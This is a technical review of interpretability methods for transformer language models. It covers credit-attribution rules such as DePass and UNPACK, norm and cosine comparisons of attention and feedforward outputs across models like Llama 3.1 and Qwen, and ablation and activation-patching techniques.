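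DePass scored all 11,008 neurons in one layer of Llama 2 7B in 7 seconds, compared with 321 seconds for removing the neurons one at a time. When Hong and colleagues masked the neurons and heads with the highest DePass scores, accuracy fell more than when they chose components by vector length or by a first-order estimate.

### UNPACK

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, treat attention and feedforward sublayers as two versions of the same operation. Each computes scores S, turns them into weights with a function φ, and adds up values U with those weights:

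output = Σ over entries i of φ(S)_i U_i

In attention, the entries are source positions, the scores compare queries with keys, and φ is the softmax. In a feedforward network, the entries are neurons, the scores are their pre-activation sums, φ is the activation function, and the values are the write directions. Chen and colleagues' method, UNPACK, fixes the weights φ(S) as computed in the actual run and passes credit backwards from the predicted token's logit.

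In a feedforward network, the method first divides the credit among the neurons according to how much each one added in the relevant direction. It then divides each neuron's credit among the earlier components in proportion to what they supplied to the neuron's sum. Biases get no credit. In the toy layer, x gets 2/3 and a gets 1/3, the same as with integrated gradients from zero.

Proportional shares become unstable when contributions nearly cancel. In an earlier example, x supplied 3 to a neuron's sum and a supplied −2. These add up to 1, so strict proportions would give 3 times the neuron's credit to x and −2 times to a. UNPACK prevents this by setting a minimum divisor of 0.8 times the sum of the absolute contributions. Here that is 0.8 × 5 = 4, so the shares are 0.75 and −0.5. They add up to 0.25, so three quarters of the credit is lost. Without the minimum, UNPACK's ranking of input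 tokens was hardly better than chance in a test on 15 prompts.

UNPACK gives a third of an attention head's credit to the components that shaped the query, a third to those that shaped the key, and a third to those that supplied the value. DePass follows only the values, so a token that affected where a head attended, but not what the head copied, gets no credit from that head.

Chen and colleagues checked part of the method against ablation in five Pythia models (160 million to 6.9 billion parameters). They scored how strongly each component feeds later attention or feedforward sublayers. For feedforward sublayers, the score is the length of the vector the component supplies to the neurons' sums. They then subtracted the component's output from the inputs of all later sublayers of one type and measured the rise in perplexity.

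The researchers compared the two orderings within each layer using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.72 to 0.86 for attention, depending on the model, and 0.86 to 0.96 for feedforward networks. So the scores predict well which components later sublayers depend on. But the researchers tested only about five components per layer, chosen to cover a wide range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. The scores also come from an earlier stage of the calculation than the credits, so the correlations don't test the proportional rule.

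The credits can differ from causal effects. Chen and colleagues studied GPT-2 Small on a task in which the model has to complete a sentence with the name that occurred only once. Earlier interventions had identified the heads involved. When control prompts without a repeated name replaced the task prompts, one of these heads, in the fourth layer, fell from 4.4% to 0.2% of the credit flowing into a group of later heads. A head in the first layer rose from 10.8% to 14.7%. Attention heads in the first layer received a lot of credit whether or not the model was doing the task, much like a bias.

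High credit therefore doesn't show that a component matters for a particular task. But a component with constant credit can still matter, since two of the first-layer heads belong to the previously identified set.

Finally, Chen and colleagues replaced token embeddings with zeros, starting with either the most or the least important tokens according to each method. A better ranking produces a larger gap between the two probability curves. The gap was 0.085 for UNPACK, 0.084 for an older method called Information Flow Routes, and −0.001 for a random order. Information Flow Routes never assigns negative credit and gives the same scores whichever token the researcher asks about, so two quite different rules can do almost equally well on this test. Chen and colleagues note that no ground truth exists for deciding between attribution methods.

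### One layer in one step or two

*LIG* tests whether integrated gradients, used as an attribution rule for BERT, gives consistent results by comparing a calculation for the whole layer with one that combines separate results for the two sublayers. The test uses 1,700 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated English text.

The separate calculation first finds each source token's share in each head's output and then each head's share in the new state. Suppose a token accounts for 0.6 of one head's output and 0.2 of another's, and these heads account for 0.7 and 0.3 of the new state. The token's combined share is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.48. *LIG* measures the distance between the combined shares and those for the whole layer. This distance is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical and 1.41 when each set gives everything to a different token.

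The smallest average distance was 0.214 when the whole-layer calculation used the target token's own state as its baseline, and 0.769 when it used a zero baseline. According to the paper, these numbers shouldn't be compared directly, because changing the baseline also changes the whole-layer shares that the combined shares have to match. Even at 0.214, the combined shares are close to the whole-layer shares but don't match them.

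The residual connection probably explains much of the gap. The separate calculation covers only paths through attention heads, whereas the whole-layer calculation also includes the direct path from a token's old state to its new one. That direct path gets no credit when the baseline is the token's own state, because nothing changes along it, but it can get a lot when the baseline is zero. A third version started from the token's own state but added an estimate of that token's own contribution. Its distance was 0.784, as we would expect if this explanation is right.

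The choice of baseline for the feedforward step made almost no difference, at most about 0.001. The attention step mattered more. With the target token's state as the whole-layer baseline, adding an estimate of the token's own share to the attention step raised the distance from 0.214 to 0.239. The paper tests only BERT, a small post-norm model. According to the paper, the straight path from a baseline to the real input may also pass through states unlike any the model normally produces, so the gradients there may reflect little of its usual behaviour.

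### How feedforward networks change the mixture of tokens

A feedforward network can't bring in information from other positions, but it can change the proportions of the tokens already mixed into its input. Suppose one token has contributed (2, 0) to the state and another (0, 1), so the first contribution is twice as long. A neuron that reads only the second coordinate and writes (0, 3) would change the second contribution to (0, 4) and leave the first unchanged, making the second twice as long as the first.

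Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, measured this effect in BERT, GPT-2 and related models. They traced each token's contribution through attention and then used integrated gradients with a zero baseline to divide every neuron's activation among the tokens. Each token's weight in the mixture was the length of its resulting vector. They defined the change as one minus the rank correlation between the weights before and after the feedforward network.

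On 992 passages from Wikipedia, the average change in the mixture per layer was 0.21 in BERT and 0.15 in GPT-2. Normalisation changed the mixture more, by 0.27 in BERT and 0.38 in GPT-2. So attention weights alone don't fully show how a layer combines tokens.

In the early layers, the feedforward networks often strengthened connections between pieces of the same word. In other layers, the strengthened connections included those between words that form a fixed expression. The strengthening correlated only weakly (0.06 to 0.14) with a standard measure of how often words occur together, so co-occurrence alone doesn't explain it. The categories are less certain, because one researcher assigned them by hand to the 50 most strengthened pairs in each layer.

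Much of the change disappeared before the next sublayer received the state. In most layers, the state that bypasses the feedforward network was more than twice as long as the network's output, so adding the two largely restored the earlier proportions. The following normalisation then shrank a few coordinates in which the feedforward output was unusually large. When Kobayashi and colleagues left out the 1% of coordinates that normalisation reduces most, the feedforward networks' average change dropped to 0.09 for BERT and 0.02 for GPT-2. Dividing up only m can therefore exaggerate how much the feedforward network changes the mixture that later sublayers receive.

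### Gated neurons

GPT-2 and the Pythia models have ordinary neurons with one read direction, but most current models don't. According to *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a gated design called SwiGLU has become standard both in models with one feedforward network per layer and in mixtures of experts. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) defines the activation of a SwiGLU neuron as

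Swish(u · w_gate) × (u · w_in)

Here w_gate and w_in are the neuron's two read directions. *Learning Less Is More* (2026) points out that the neuron writes little unless signals along both directions are present. An attribution rule therefore has to divide the credit between the two factors before dividing it between x and a.

We can see how much this matters by replacing the toy neuron with a gated one that has the activation ReLU(u2) × u1 and the write direction (0.5, 0). Attention supplies the gate's input, u2 = 1, and x supplies the other factor, u1 = 2. The activation is 2, so m is again (1, 0). Freezing the gate gives the whole credit of 1 to x, while freezing the other factor gives it all to a. Both choices make the neuron linear and account for m exactly.

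Golden freezes the gate, so attention would get no credit here, although the neuron would output zero without it. For gated neurons, *RelP* (2025), a method for finding the components behind a prediction, uses a "half-rule" that gives each factor half the credit. Each factor of this neuron gets 0.5, the same as under Shapley values and integrated gradients from zero.

The published formula for DePass has only one read direction per neuron, but Hong and colleagues tested it on Llama and Qwen2 models, whose gated neurons have two. Using the gate's direction would give shares of 0.27 for x and 0.73 for a, while using the other direction would give 0.88 for x and 0.12 for a.

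*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compares the gate and non-gate factors in small language models whose feedforward networks weaken an internal signal related to truth. For pairs of contrasting inputs, the researchers froze one factor at its average over the pair and let the other vary as usual. Freezing the non-gate factor restored two to eight times as much of the signal as freezing the gate did. For this signal, a rule that freezes the gate would therefore keep the more important factor, but that may not hold for other signals.

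The same experiment shows that the result depends heavily on where the freezing happens. The researchers averaged the gate after its activation function. Averaging before the function reversed the sign of the result, because applying the function to an average gives a different value from averaging its outputs.

The researchers couldn't apply the comparison to the study's two mixture-of-experts models because different tokens use different experts. The router's choice of experts is also a further selection that an attribution rule has to handle.

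### Why the neuron fired

One objection to all rules that freeze selections is that they leave out how a neuron became active, which is the step that most needs explaining. In the original toy layer, the frozen gate credits a with 2. Subtracting that credit leaves 4 − 5 = −1, but the real neuron writes 0 without a. The credits show how an active neuron's output adds up, but not that attention activated it.

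Inactive neurons are an even clearer case. Suppose that x supplies 4 to the neuron's sum and attention supplies −3, while the bias is still −2.5. Without attention, the neuron would have an activation of 1.5 and write (3, 0), but with attention it writes nothing. The frozen multiplier is 0, so attention gets no credit for preventing that output. DePass and UNPACK also give attention no credit, because both divide only what a neuron wrote.

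Hong and colleagues regard freezing as an advantage. With attention weights and activations fixed, no second-order effects remain, and the components add up exactly to the model's real state. They also argue that removing components is indirect and can introduce its own artefacts. This is a good defence of the decomposition, but an exact sum can still leave out why a neuron was active.

Golden's method freezes the non-linear parts of Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, then reproduces the final state using one matrix per input token, with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. Golden called these descriptions locally linear in an earlier version of the work, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), but states in the later version that they hold only at the exact input, not in its neighbourhood. Golden accepts that every new input needs a new calculation and presents the method as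 a complement to others.

Some frozen calculations carry over to new inputs. In Gemma 2B, Nguyễn froze the path from the embedding of "France" through one attention head to the logit of "Paris". The same matrix turned other countries' embeddings into high logits for their capitals. This path contained no feedforward neurons, so the result doesn't show that frozen neurons would generalise too.

UNPACK comes closest to answering the objection, because it credits both the components that produced a neuron's sum and those that shaped a head's queries and keys. It can therefore identify which components supplied an active neuron's input, but not whether the neuron would have fired without them. Chen and colleagues say that their credits measure contribution to the computation that took place and should complement interventions, not replace them. They could tell that the first-layer heads received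 constant credit only by comparing the task with matched control prompts, which they didn't have for another task they studied, completing a range of years.

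## Measuring how much each sublayer writes

Comparing the sizes of a and m requires no attribution rule. A researcher only has to calculate the length of each recorded vector and its direction relative to the stream.

### Norms, shares and cosines

The simplest measure is the norm, the length of a vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A norm is hard to interpret alone. An output of length 5 can turn a state of length 10 in a new direction but hardly affects a state of length 500. Many papers therefore use the relative norm, which divides the length of an output by the length of the state it joins:

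attention: ‖a‖ / ‖x‖

feedforward: ‖m‖ / ‖x + a‖

whole layer: ‖a + m‖ / ‖x‖

Attention's norm share compares the two sublayers with each other:

‖a‖ / (‖a‖ + ‖m‖)

Some papers give the ratio ‖m‖ / ‖a‖ instead. A ratio of 3 corresponds to an attention share of 25%. Unlike the projection share that Mickus and colleagues used for BERT, the norm share ignores direction, so it always lies between zero and one.

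The cosine between a sublayer's output and the stream compares only their directions. It is a · x / (‖a‖ ‖x‖) for attention and m · (x + a) / (‖m‖ ‖x + a‖) for the feedforward network. Csordás and colleagues take a positive cosine to mean that the sublayer is strengthening features already in the stream, a negative one to mean that it is erasing them, and a cosine of zero to mean that it is writing new ones. This interpretation assumes that the model represents each feature, such as "this word is plural", as a direction in the stream.

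In the toy layer, where x = (2, 0), a = (0, 1) and m = (1, 0), the measures are:

| Measure | Attention | Feedforward |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | 1 | 1 |
| Relative norm | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Norm share | 50% | 50% |
| Cosine with the stream | 0 | 0.89 |

The feedforward network has the lower relative norm only because attention has already increased the state's norm from 2 to 2.24. The cosines show that attention wrote in a new direction, while the feedforward network wrote mostly along the state's existing direction.

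### What the measures miss

Norms don't show whether two outputs cancel. If attention wrote (0, 1) and the feedforward network wrote (0, −0.9), attention's norm share would be 53%, but the layer would change the state by only (0, 0.1). The length of the update depends on a third quantity as well as the two norms:

‖a + m‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖m‖² + 2 a · m

The norm share leaves out a · m, so it misses any cancellation between a and m. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found that the updates of adjacent layers partly cancel, with an average cosine of about −0.2 over a large body of text. At this cosine, the sum of two equally long updates is about 11% shorter than if they were at right angles. Adjacent updates are unlikely to be independent, because the second layer's input includes the first layer's output. If they were independent random vectors with 4,096 dimensions, a cosine below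 −0.1 would be more than six standard deviations from the mean. The paper's cosines compare whole layers, so they don't measure how much a and m cancel within one layer.

Relative norms also tend to fall with depth because the stream gets longer. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a short derivation. If every layer adds an independent random vector of length 1, the expected squared lengths add up, so the stream's length after L layers is about √L. The next update then has a relative norm of about 1/√L. In an 80-layer model, this would be 0.32 for layer 11, 0.16 for layer 41 and 0.11 for layer 80, even though all three layers write vectors of the same length.

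The stream grows faster when the updates point in similar directions. According to *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026), its growth can be roughly linear early in training, when outputs often point the same way as the embedding. In that paper's experiments, standard models had streams up to 120 times as long as those in a design that prevents this growth.

A model can compensate by writing longer vectors in later layers. Csordás and colleagues point out that weight decay, a training method that penalises large weights, discourages this. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* suggests that the learned factors γ in models' normalisations let them write longer vectors despite the penalty. Srivastava and Kanan found that in Gemma 2 9B and GLM-4 9B, which also normalise sublayer outputs, the factors on the feedforward outputs grow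 almost steadily with depth.

A few very large coordinates can also dominate a norm. Suppose a state has 4,095 coordinates of size 1 and one of size 300. Its length is 307, but without the large coordinate it would be 64. The large coordinate therefore reduces the relative norm of an output of length 16 from 0.25 to 0.05.

Researchers call such coordinates massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) argues that a coordinate can become very large without much effect on the next sublayer's computation, because normalisation removes the state's scale. This argument works best when all coordinates grow together. If one grows alone, the state's direction changes, and normalisation shrinks the others.

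Massive activations often occur at the first token of a text, which makes averages over tokens misleading. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) reports a 310-fold spike in the norm at the first position of Llama 3.1 8B. If one token in a hundred had a state 310 times as long as the others, it would account for 76% of the average norm. Averaging each token's relative norm reduces this problem in most layers, but not in the layer where the spike begins, because the first token's relative norm is enormous there. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the spike to the combined effect of the feedforward network and the normalisation before it in a single layer. An average norm would make the feedforward network look dominant in that layer even if it wrote little for most tokens.

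The cosine has a different weakness. As Csordás and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show new features if the same output also erases or strengthens old ones. For a state (2, 0) and an output (−1, 3), the cosine is −0.32, which suggests erasure, although most of the output's length lies in a new direction. Erasing and strengthening can also offset each other. For a state (2, 2) and an output (−1, 1), the cosine is zero, but the sublayer has weakened one existing feature and strengthened another. Interpreting the cosine is even less reliable if the model stores features in overlapping directions, as many researchers believe.

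### Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3

Csordás and colleagues measured relative norms and cosines in the 8B, 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 and the 8B, 14B and 32B versions of Qwen 3, all of which are pre-norm. Their main results come from Llama 3.1 70B on ten randomly chosen problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions.

In Llama 3.1 70B, the residual stream grew quickly with depth, while the sublayer outputs grew more slowly. Relative norms stayed fairly steady through the first half of the model, then dropped sharply near the middle, with the largest drop in attention. They rose again only in the last few layers.

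Accumulation alone doesn't explain this shape. If the updates were independent and equal in length, the relative norm would fall fastest in the first layers and only gradually around the middle. The late layers of Llama 3.1 70B therefore write less relative to the stream than this simple growth model predicts.

The cosine was close to zero in the first layer, mostly positive in the next few, and mostly negative for the rest of the first half. It switched abruptly to positive near the middle, around the point where the relative norms dropped. Csordás and colleagues infer that the model first collects context from neighbouring tokens, later removes some existing information, and finally strengthens what remains.

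The drop and the sign change aren't independent pieces of evidence. If an update has relative norm r and cosine c with the stream, the squared length of the stream is multiplied by

1 + 2rc + r²

With r = 0.3 and c = −0.15, the stream's length doesn't change. With c = +0.15, it grows by about 9% per layer and more than doubles in ten layers. Switching to positive cosines therefore makes the stream grow faster, which lowers the relative norms of later outputs.

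Llama 3.1 8B and 405B gave similar results. The relative norms were more stable in Qwen 3, especially in the 14B model. The 32B model was an exception, with early layers contributing less than late ones. The pattern of cosines was similar in all the models, so the sign change is a more general finding than the drop in relative norm, which is strongest in Llama.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, tested for the sign change in twelve models with the Qwen2.5 architecture, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including some trained to write out long chains of reasoning. For each model and each of three tests, ranging from everyday sentence completion to competition mathematics, they averaged the cosines for attention, the feedforward network and the whole layer, and found the depth where the average turned positive. This depth was between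 56% and 75% of the way through the model in 35 of the 36 cases, and it did not shift consistently with model size, reasoning training or problem difficulty.

Zhang and colleagues found a related pattern in Qwen3-8B on ten GSM8K problems. The outer layers tended to strengthen existing directions in the residual stream, while the middle layers wrote updates at right angles to the stream or opposed to it.

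Sublayer outputs were already short relative to the stream in older models. *Deja Vu* (2023) found that in OPT, a family of open models, the cosine between the states before and after a sublayer was close to 1, while the cosine between a sublayer's input state and its output was close to 0. The exception was the first layer, where outputs were longer than the state. Both cosines are possible together because an output at right angles to the stream, with a relative norm of 0.2, would leave a cosine of 0.98 between the old and new states.

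High similarity between neighbouring states is therefore weak evidence that a layer does little. Gahtan and colleagues make this point with a measure called effective depth. For a model with L layers it is

L / (1 + 2 Σ over k from 1 to L − 1 of (1 − k/L) ρ(k))

where ρ(k) is the average similarity between states k layers apart. It equals 1 if all the states are alike and L if they are unrelated. But even if every layer wrote in a completely new direction, the effective depth would be only 2L/(L + 1), which is less than 2 at any depth, because each state contains all the earlier updates.

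The researchers tested sixteen models on 10,000 text passages, and fifteen were 20 to 44% below this reference value. The exception, Gemma 3 12B, also fell below it once they gave every token's state the same length before averaging. Correlated updates explain most of the gap. The similarity measure doesn't distinguish reinforcing updates from canceling ones, so this result is compatible with the negative cosines between adjacent layers.

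### Late layers still matter for the current token

Late layers can be important despite their small relative norms. In the layer-skipping experiments described earlier, skipping late layers had little effect on the updates that followed. But when Csordás and colleagues measured the change in the model's output probabilities, skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B mattered about as much as skipping one in the first half.

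Another version of the experiment separated a layer's effect on the current token from its effect on future ones. The researchers skipped the layer only up to a chosen position in the text and measured the effect only on the positions after it. Apart from a few near the top, most layers in the second half had almost no effect on later computations. They also affected predictions much less than early layers did. This suggests that late layers mainly adjust the prediction for their own token and write little that attention uses at later positions.

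Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, made all layers of the 70B model somewhat more important for future predictions, but the difference between the halves remained. In Qwen 3 32B, however, the early layers depended little on what earlier layers had written at previous positions, and most of the combining began around layer 40.

Csordás and colleagues describe the second half as seemingly wasteful because it refines probabilities instead of building new features for later layers. Hu and colleagues go further and call the layers after the sign change "ineffective" because they don't combine features. The output measurements don't show that these layers are ineffective in the ordinary sense. A late update can be short compared with the stream and still raise the logit of the right token, and a positive cosine doesn't rule out new features.

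### Image tokens and text tokens

Vision-language models process image patches as tokens alongside text, so researchers can compare the sublayers' effects on the two. *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala et al., 2026) measures the lengths of attention and feedforward output vectors in three such models on 100 to 200 captioned images, but gives no confidence intervals.

In PaliGemma-3B, which has 18 layers and turns each image into 1,024 tokens, attention accounted for 40 to 60% of the total in most layers, for both image and text tokens. In the last layer, the feedforward norm for image tokens rose from about 100 to 400, and its share exceeded 80%. For text tokens, the feedforward norm also jumped to about 100 at layer 7, where the norm for image tokens hardly changed. An average over text tokens can't show whether the norm jumped for all of them or only for a few with massive activations.

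The other two models had different profiles. In Qwen2-VL-2B, attention wrote more than the feedforward networks until the late layers, where the feedforward norm rose sharply. Before that rise, attention's share for text tokens was nearly 60 to 70%. In PaliGemma2-10B, the feedforward networks wrote more for image tokens in the early layers, and attention wrote more afterwards. For text tokens, attention's share was over 90% throughout.

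The PaliGemma2-10B result may not be comparable with the others. Its language model, Gemma 2, normalises sublayer outputs, so the shares depend on whether they are measured before or after that step. Even without this model, the shares for PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-2B differ enough to show that one model's shares are a poor guide to another's.

### Phases of next-token prediction

*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) compares sublayer norms on a much larger sample of about 16 million tokens from web text, code, scientific papers and other sources. It covers eight models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

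To divide each model into phases, they trained a map at every layer that predicts the model's final output from the current state. They then identified the directions that each map changes most and compared them between neighbouring layers. The similarity rose in the early layers, stayed nearly level in the middle and fell towards the end. The boundaries between these stages gave three phases:

| Phase | Average part of the model's depth | Feedforward and attention norms |
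|---|---|---|
| Early | 19.8% ± 6.9 | Feedforward 2.4 to 3.2 times as long in Qwen2.5, more balanced in OLMo 2 |
| Middle | 59.0% ± 12.4 | More balanced in both families |
| Late | 21.2% ± 8.6 | Feedforward longer in both families |

In the early layers of Qwen2.5, the feedforward update's norm is 2.4 to 3.2 times the attention update's, so attention accounts for 24 to 29% of the two norms combined. Lombardo and colleagues attribute the more even balance in OLMo 2 to a parallel design. This explanation is doubtful because Srivastava and Kanan describe output normalisation in OLMo 2, which would bring the two norms closer together without parallel layers.

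Updates grew longer with depth, becoming up to ten times as long in the late phase. This is consistent with the small relative norms in Llama because the stream grows too, and Llama's relative norms also rose in the last few layers.

Lombardo and colleagues also found that updates were nearly at right angles to the stream throughout. They used the absolute value of the cosine, which hides its sign, so a small cosine that is negative in one half of the model and positive in the other would fit both their results and those of Hu and colleagues.

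But the phase boundaries don't coincide with the sign change. In Qwen2.5, the late phase spans nearly the same number of layers across model sizes, while the depth of the sign change grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. A model's second half and its late phase are therefore different groups of layers. Lombardo and colleagues suggest that feedforward networks retrieve stored information in the late phase and write the final prediction, but they didn't test this with interventions.

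### Opposite effects on effective rank

Two sublayers can write vectors of equal length and still have opposite effects on how the tokens of a prompt differ from one another. Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, measured this with effective rank. The calculation subtracts the average state from every token's state, finds the main directions in which the tokens vary, and works out the fraction p_i of the total variance along each one. The effective rank is

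exp(−Σ over i of p_i log p_i)

Two directions with equal variance give an effective rank of 2, which falls to 1.38 if one of them has 90% of the variance.

In multiple-choice prompts, effective rank fell to a minimum partway through the model and then rose. Eliasof recorded the state at the layer where this minimum occurred, before attention, after attention and after the feedforward network. Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B each received the same 240 questions, giving 480 observations.

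| Sublayer | Average relative change in effective rank | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | +5.4% | +1.3% to +10.6% |
| Feedforward | −6.6% | −12.9% to −1.7% |

In all six combinations of model and question set, attention raised the rank and the feedforward network lowered it. The intervals exclude zero but are wide, and the figures cover only the layer where the rank was lowest.

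The signs are surprising because attention averages information from different tokens, so one might expect it to make their vectors more alike. They also seem to conflict with Sonkar and Baraniuk's finding that token vectors in BERT-like models became almost parallel without feedforward networks, but the two measurements differ. Sonkar and Baraniuk removed every feedforward network and compared the full states, including the part that all tokens share. Effective rank excludes that shared part and measures how the remaining differences are spread across directions.

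Massive activations may explain some of the feedforward effect. If one token's state is much longer than the rest, most of the variance lies along a single direction, and the effective rank is low. A feedforward network that lengthens this state further would lower the rank even if it kept the other tokens distinct. Gahtan and colleagues cite Queipo-de Llano and colleagues, who trace massive activations at the first token and this kind of compression to the same mechanism.

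Length doesn't fully explain the minimum, though. When Eliasof gave every token's centred state the same length, the minimum still occurred inside the model for 91% of 19,880 observations, compared with almost 100% before. This check doesn't show whether the two sublayers still have opposite effects.

### Which sublayer writes more

The norm comparisons give different answers for different models, depths and kinds of token:

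| Model and tokens | Early layers | Middle layers | Last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma-3B, image | About equal | About equal | Feedforward |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, text | Attention | Attention | Sharp feedforward rise |
| PaliGemma2-10B, image | Feedforward | Attention | Attention |
| PaliGemma2-10B, text | Attention | Attention | Attention |
| Qwen2.5, text | Feedforward | More balanced | Feedforward |
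| OLMo 2, text | More balanced | More balanced | Feedforward |

These results don't support a single rule for a whole model about which sublayer writes more. In the early layers, the answer differs even between Qwen2.5 and Qwen2-VL-2B, which come from the same developer. Some of the difference may come from the measurements, since one study used ordinary text and the other used images with captions, but a general rule would have to hold for both.

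A theoretical comparison is also inconclusive. *The Role of Feed-Forward Layers in Transformer Dynamics* (2026) derives a threshold strength above which the feedforward network should determine where token vectors end up. In nanoGPT, a small GPT-2-style model, the measured strength was close to the threshold and exceeded it in several early layers. The paper concludes that attention and feedforward networks interact in complicated ways and that feedforward networks may dominate only in some regions of the space.

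The closest thing to a rule is that feedforward networks write more than attention near the end of a model. This holds for all eight models that Lombardo and colleagues studied and for PaliGemma-3B, and the late feedforward rise in Qwen2-VL-2B is consistent with it. Evidence from Llama 3.1 70B also suggests it, since attention's relative norm fell more than the feedforward network's in the second half. PaliGemma2-10B is a clear exception unless its shares depend on where the outputs were measured. The pattern is therefore common in pre-norm and output-normalised language models, but it does not follow from the architecture.

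## From what a sublayer writes to its effect on the prediction

To connect a and m with the prediction, researchers either compare them with the columns of the unembedding matrix, or change them and rerun the rest of the model. The lengths of a and m don't show which tokens they make more likely, because a long vector may raise all logits equally and leave the probabilities unchanged, while a short one may change which of two close candidates is more likely.

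### The logit lens and direct logit attribution

The logit lens decodes the stream partway through the model. It takes the state after layer l and applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix W_U, as if no later layers existed:

lens_l = Norm_final(x_l) W_U

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to a 2020 post about GPT-2 by nostalgebraist. The method shows how early the right token reaches the top of the ranking. If that token ranks low in a middle layer, the stream may still hold the information in directions that later layers have yet to convert. Some researchers therefore train a separate decoding map.

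Direct logit attribution decodes each term of the sum separately, using the frozen final scale σ described earlier. With RMS normalisation, a term t contributes the following to the logit of a token whose unembedding column is w_v:

(γ ⊙ t / σ) · w_v

Differences between successive logit-lens readings usually don't match these contributions, since the lens divides each state by that state's own scale.

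In the toy layer, suppose a token's output direction is (1, 0) and there is no final normalisation. The incoming state (2, 0) then contributes 2 to the token's logit, attention's (0, 1) contributes 0, and the feedforward network's (1, 0) contributes 1, for a total of 3. The logit lens gives 2 before the layer, 2 after attention and 3 at the end. Both methods assign attention a contribution of 0, but without attention the neuron stays inactive and the logit falls from 3 to 2.

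This loss of 1 is an indirect effect because it passes through the feedforward network. The direct effect, with every other output held at its original value, is 0. McGrath and colleagues call the full change, with everything downstream recomputed, the total effect, which is −1 here.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

A component's total effect depends on what replaces its output. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its output on another prompt.

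Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling can give different results without any of them being wrong, because each measures the effect of a different replacement for attention's output. Suppose attention in the toy layer writes (0, 1) on four prompts out of five and nothing on the fifth, while x stays the same. Zero ablation lowers the logit from 3 to 2. Mean ablation replaces attention's output with (0, 0.8), so the neuron writes (0.6, 0) and the logit is 2.6. Resampling gives a logit of 3 in four cases out of five and 2 in the other, an average of 2.8.

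Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, prefer mean ablation to zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on a component's average output much as they would on a bias. Mean ablation removes the information that varies between the reference prompts and keeps what they share, so the choice of prompts determines which information the ablation tests. Resampling substitutes an output that the component actually produces, but individual results vary widely, so McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 alternative prompts.

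The measured effect of an ablation also depends on where in the block it is applied. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares two implementations that ablate the same heads in the same model on the same inputs, but at different points in the block. The effects measured for each head were almost uncorrelated between the two (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. One of the implementations was faulty, and it came from existing code.

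### Activation patching

Ablation damages a working run, while activation patching usually repairs a damaged one. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its internal vectors.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's output with the saved one.

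If the third run gives "Paris", the component's clean output was enough to restore the answer. A common score uses the logit difference between the clean and corrupted answers ("Paris" and "Rome"):

(patched difference − corrupted difference) / (clean difference − corrupted difference)

A score of 0 means no recovery, and 1 means full recovery.

Suppose the corrupted toy run has the same x but no attention output, so its logit is 2 instead of 3. Copying the clean a into this run activates the neuron and restores the logit to 3. Copying only the clean m also restores it to 3. On this token's logit, each sublayer scores 1, although there is only one unit to recover. Patching m also restores attention's contribution to m, so a high score for a feedforward output doesn't mean the network produced the answer without attention.

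### Path patching and the route through the feedforward network

Path patching replaces an output along some routes and leaves it alone along others. For attention and the feedforward network of the same layer, this means deciding separately what the stream receives and what the network reads. In the toy layer, removing attention along each route gives:

| Where attention is removed | New state | Logit | Change |
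|---|---|---|---|
| From the stream only, with m held fixed | x + F(x + a) | 3 | 0 |
| From the feedforward input only | x + a + F(x) | 2 | −1 |
| From both | x + F(x) | 2 | −1 |

A researcher can block the route through the feedforward network by recording m in the normal run and reinserting it after changing a, or keep the route open by letting the network compute m from the changed state.

Wang and colleagues introduced a version of path patching that keeps the route through the feedforward networks open. They take one head's output from a second prompt, hold all other heads at their original outputs, and recompute the feedforward networks and normalisations. They record the resulting input to a chosen receiver, such as another head's query or the final state, then insert it into a fresh run on the original prompt. Their "direct effect" on the logits therefore includes every route from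 the head through feedforward networks alone. Removing attention from the toy layer has a direct effect of −1 by this definition and 0 by McGrath and colleagues' definition.

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates what each attention head contributes through a gated feedforward network by reusing the normalisation scale and gate values from the normal run, so no head needs a separate run. These estimates add up only approximately to the network's output.

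### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small

Wang and colleagues used path patching to explain how GPT-2 Small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, the logit of the right name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the repeated name, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

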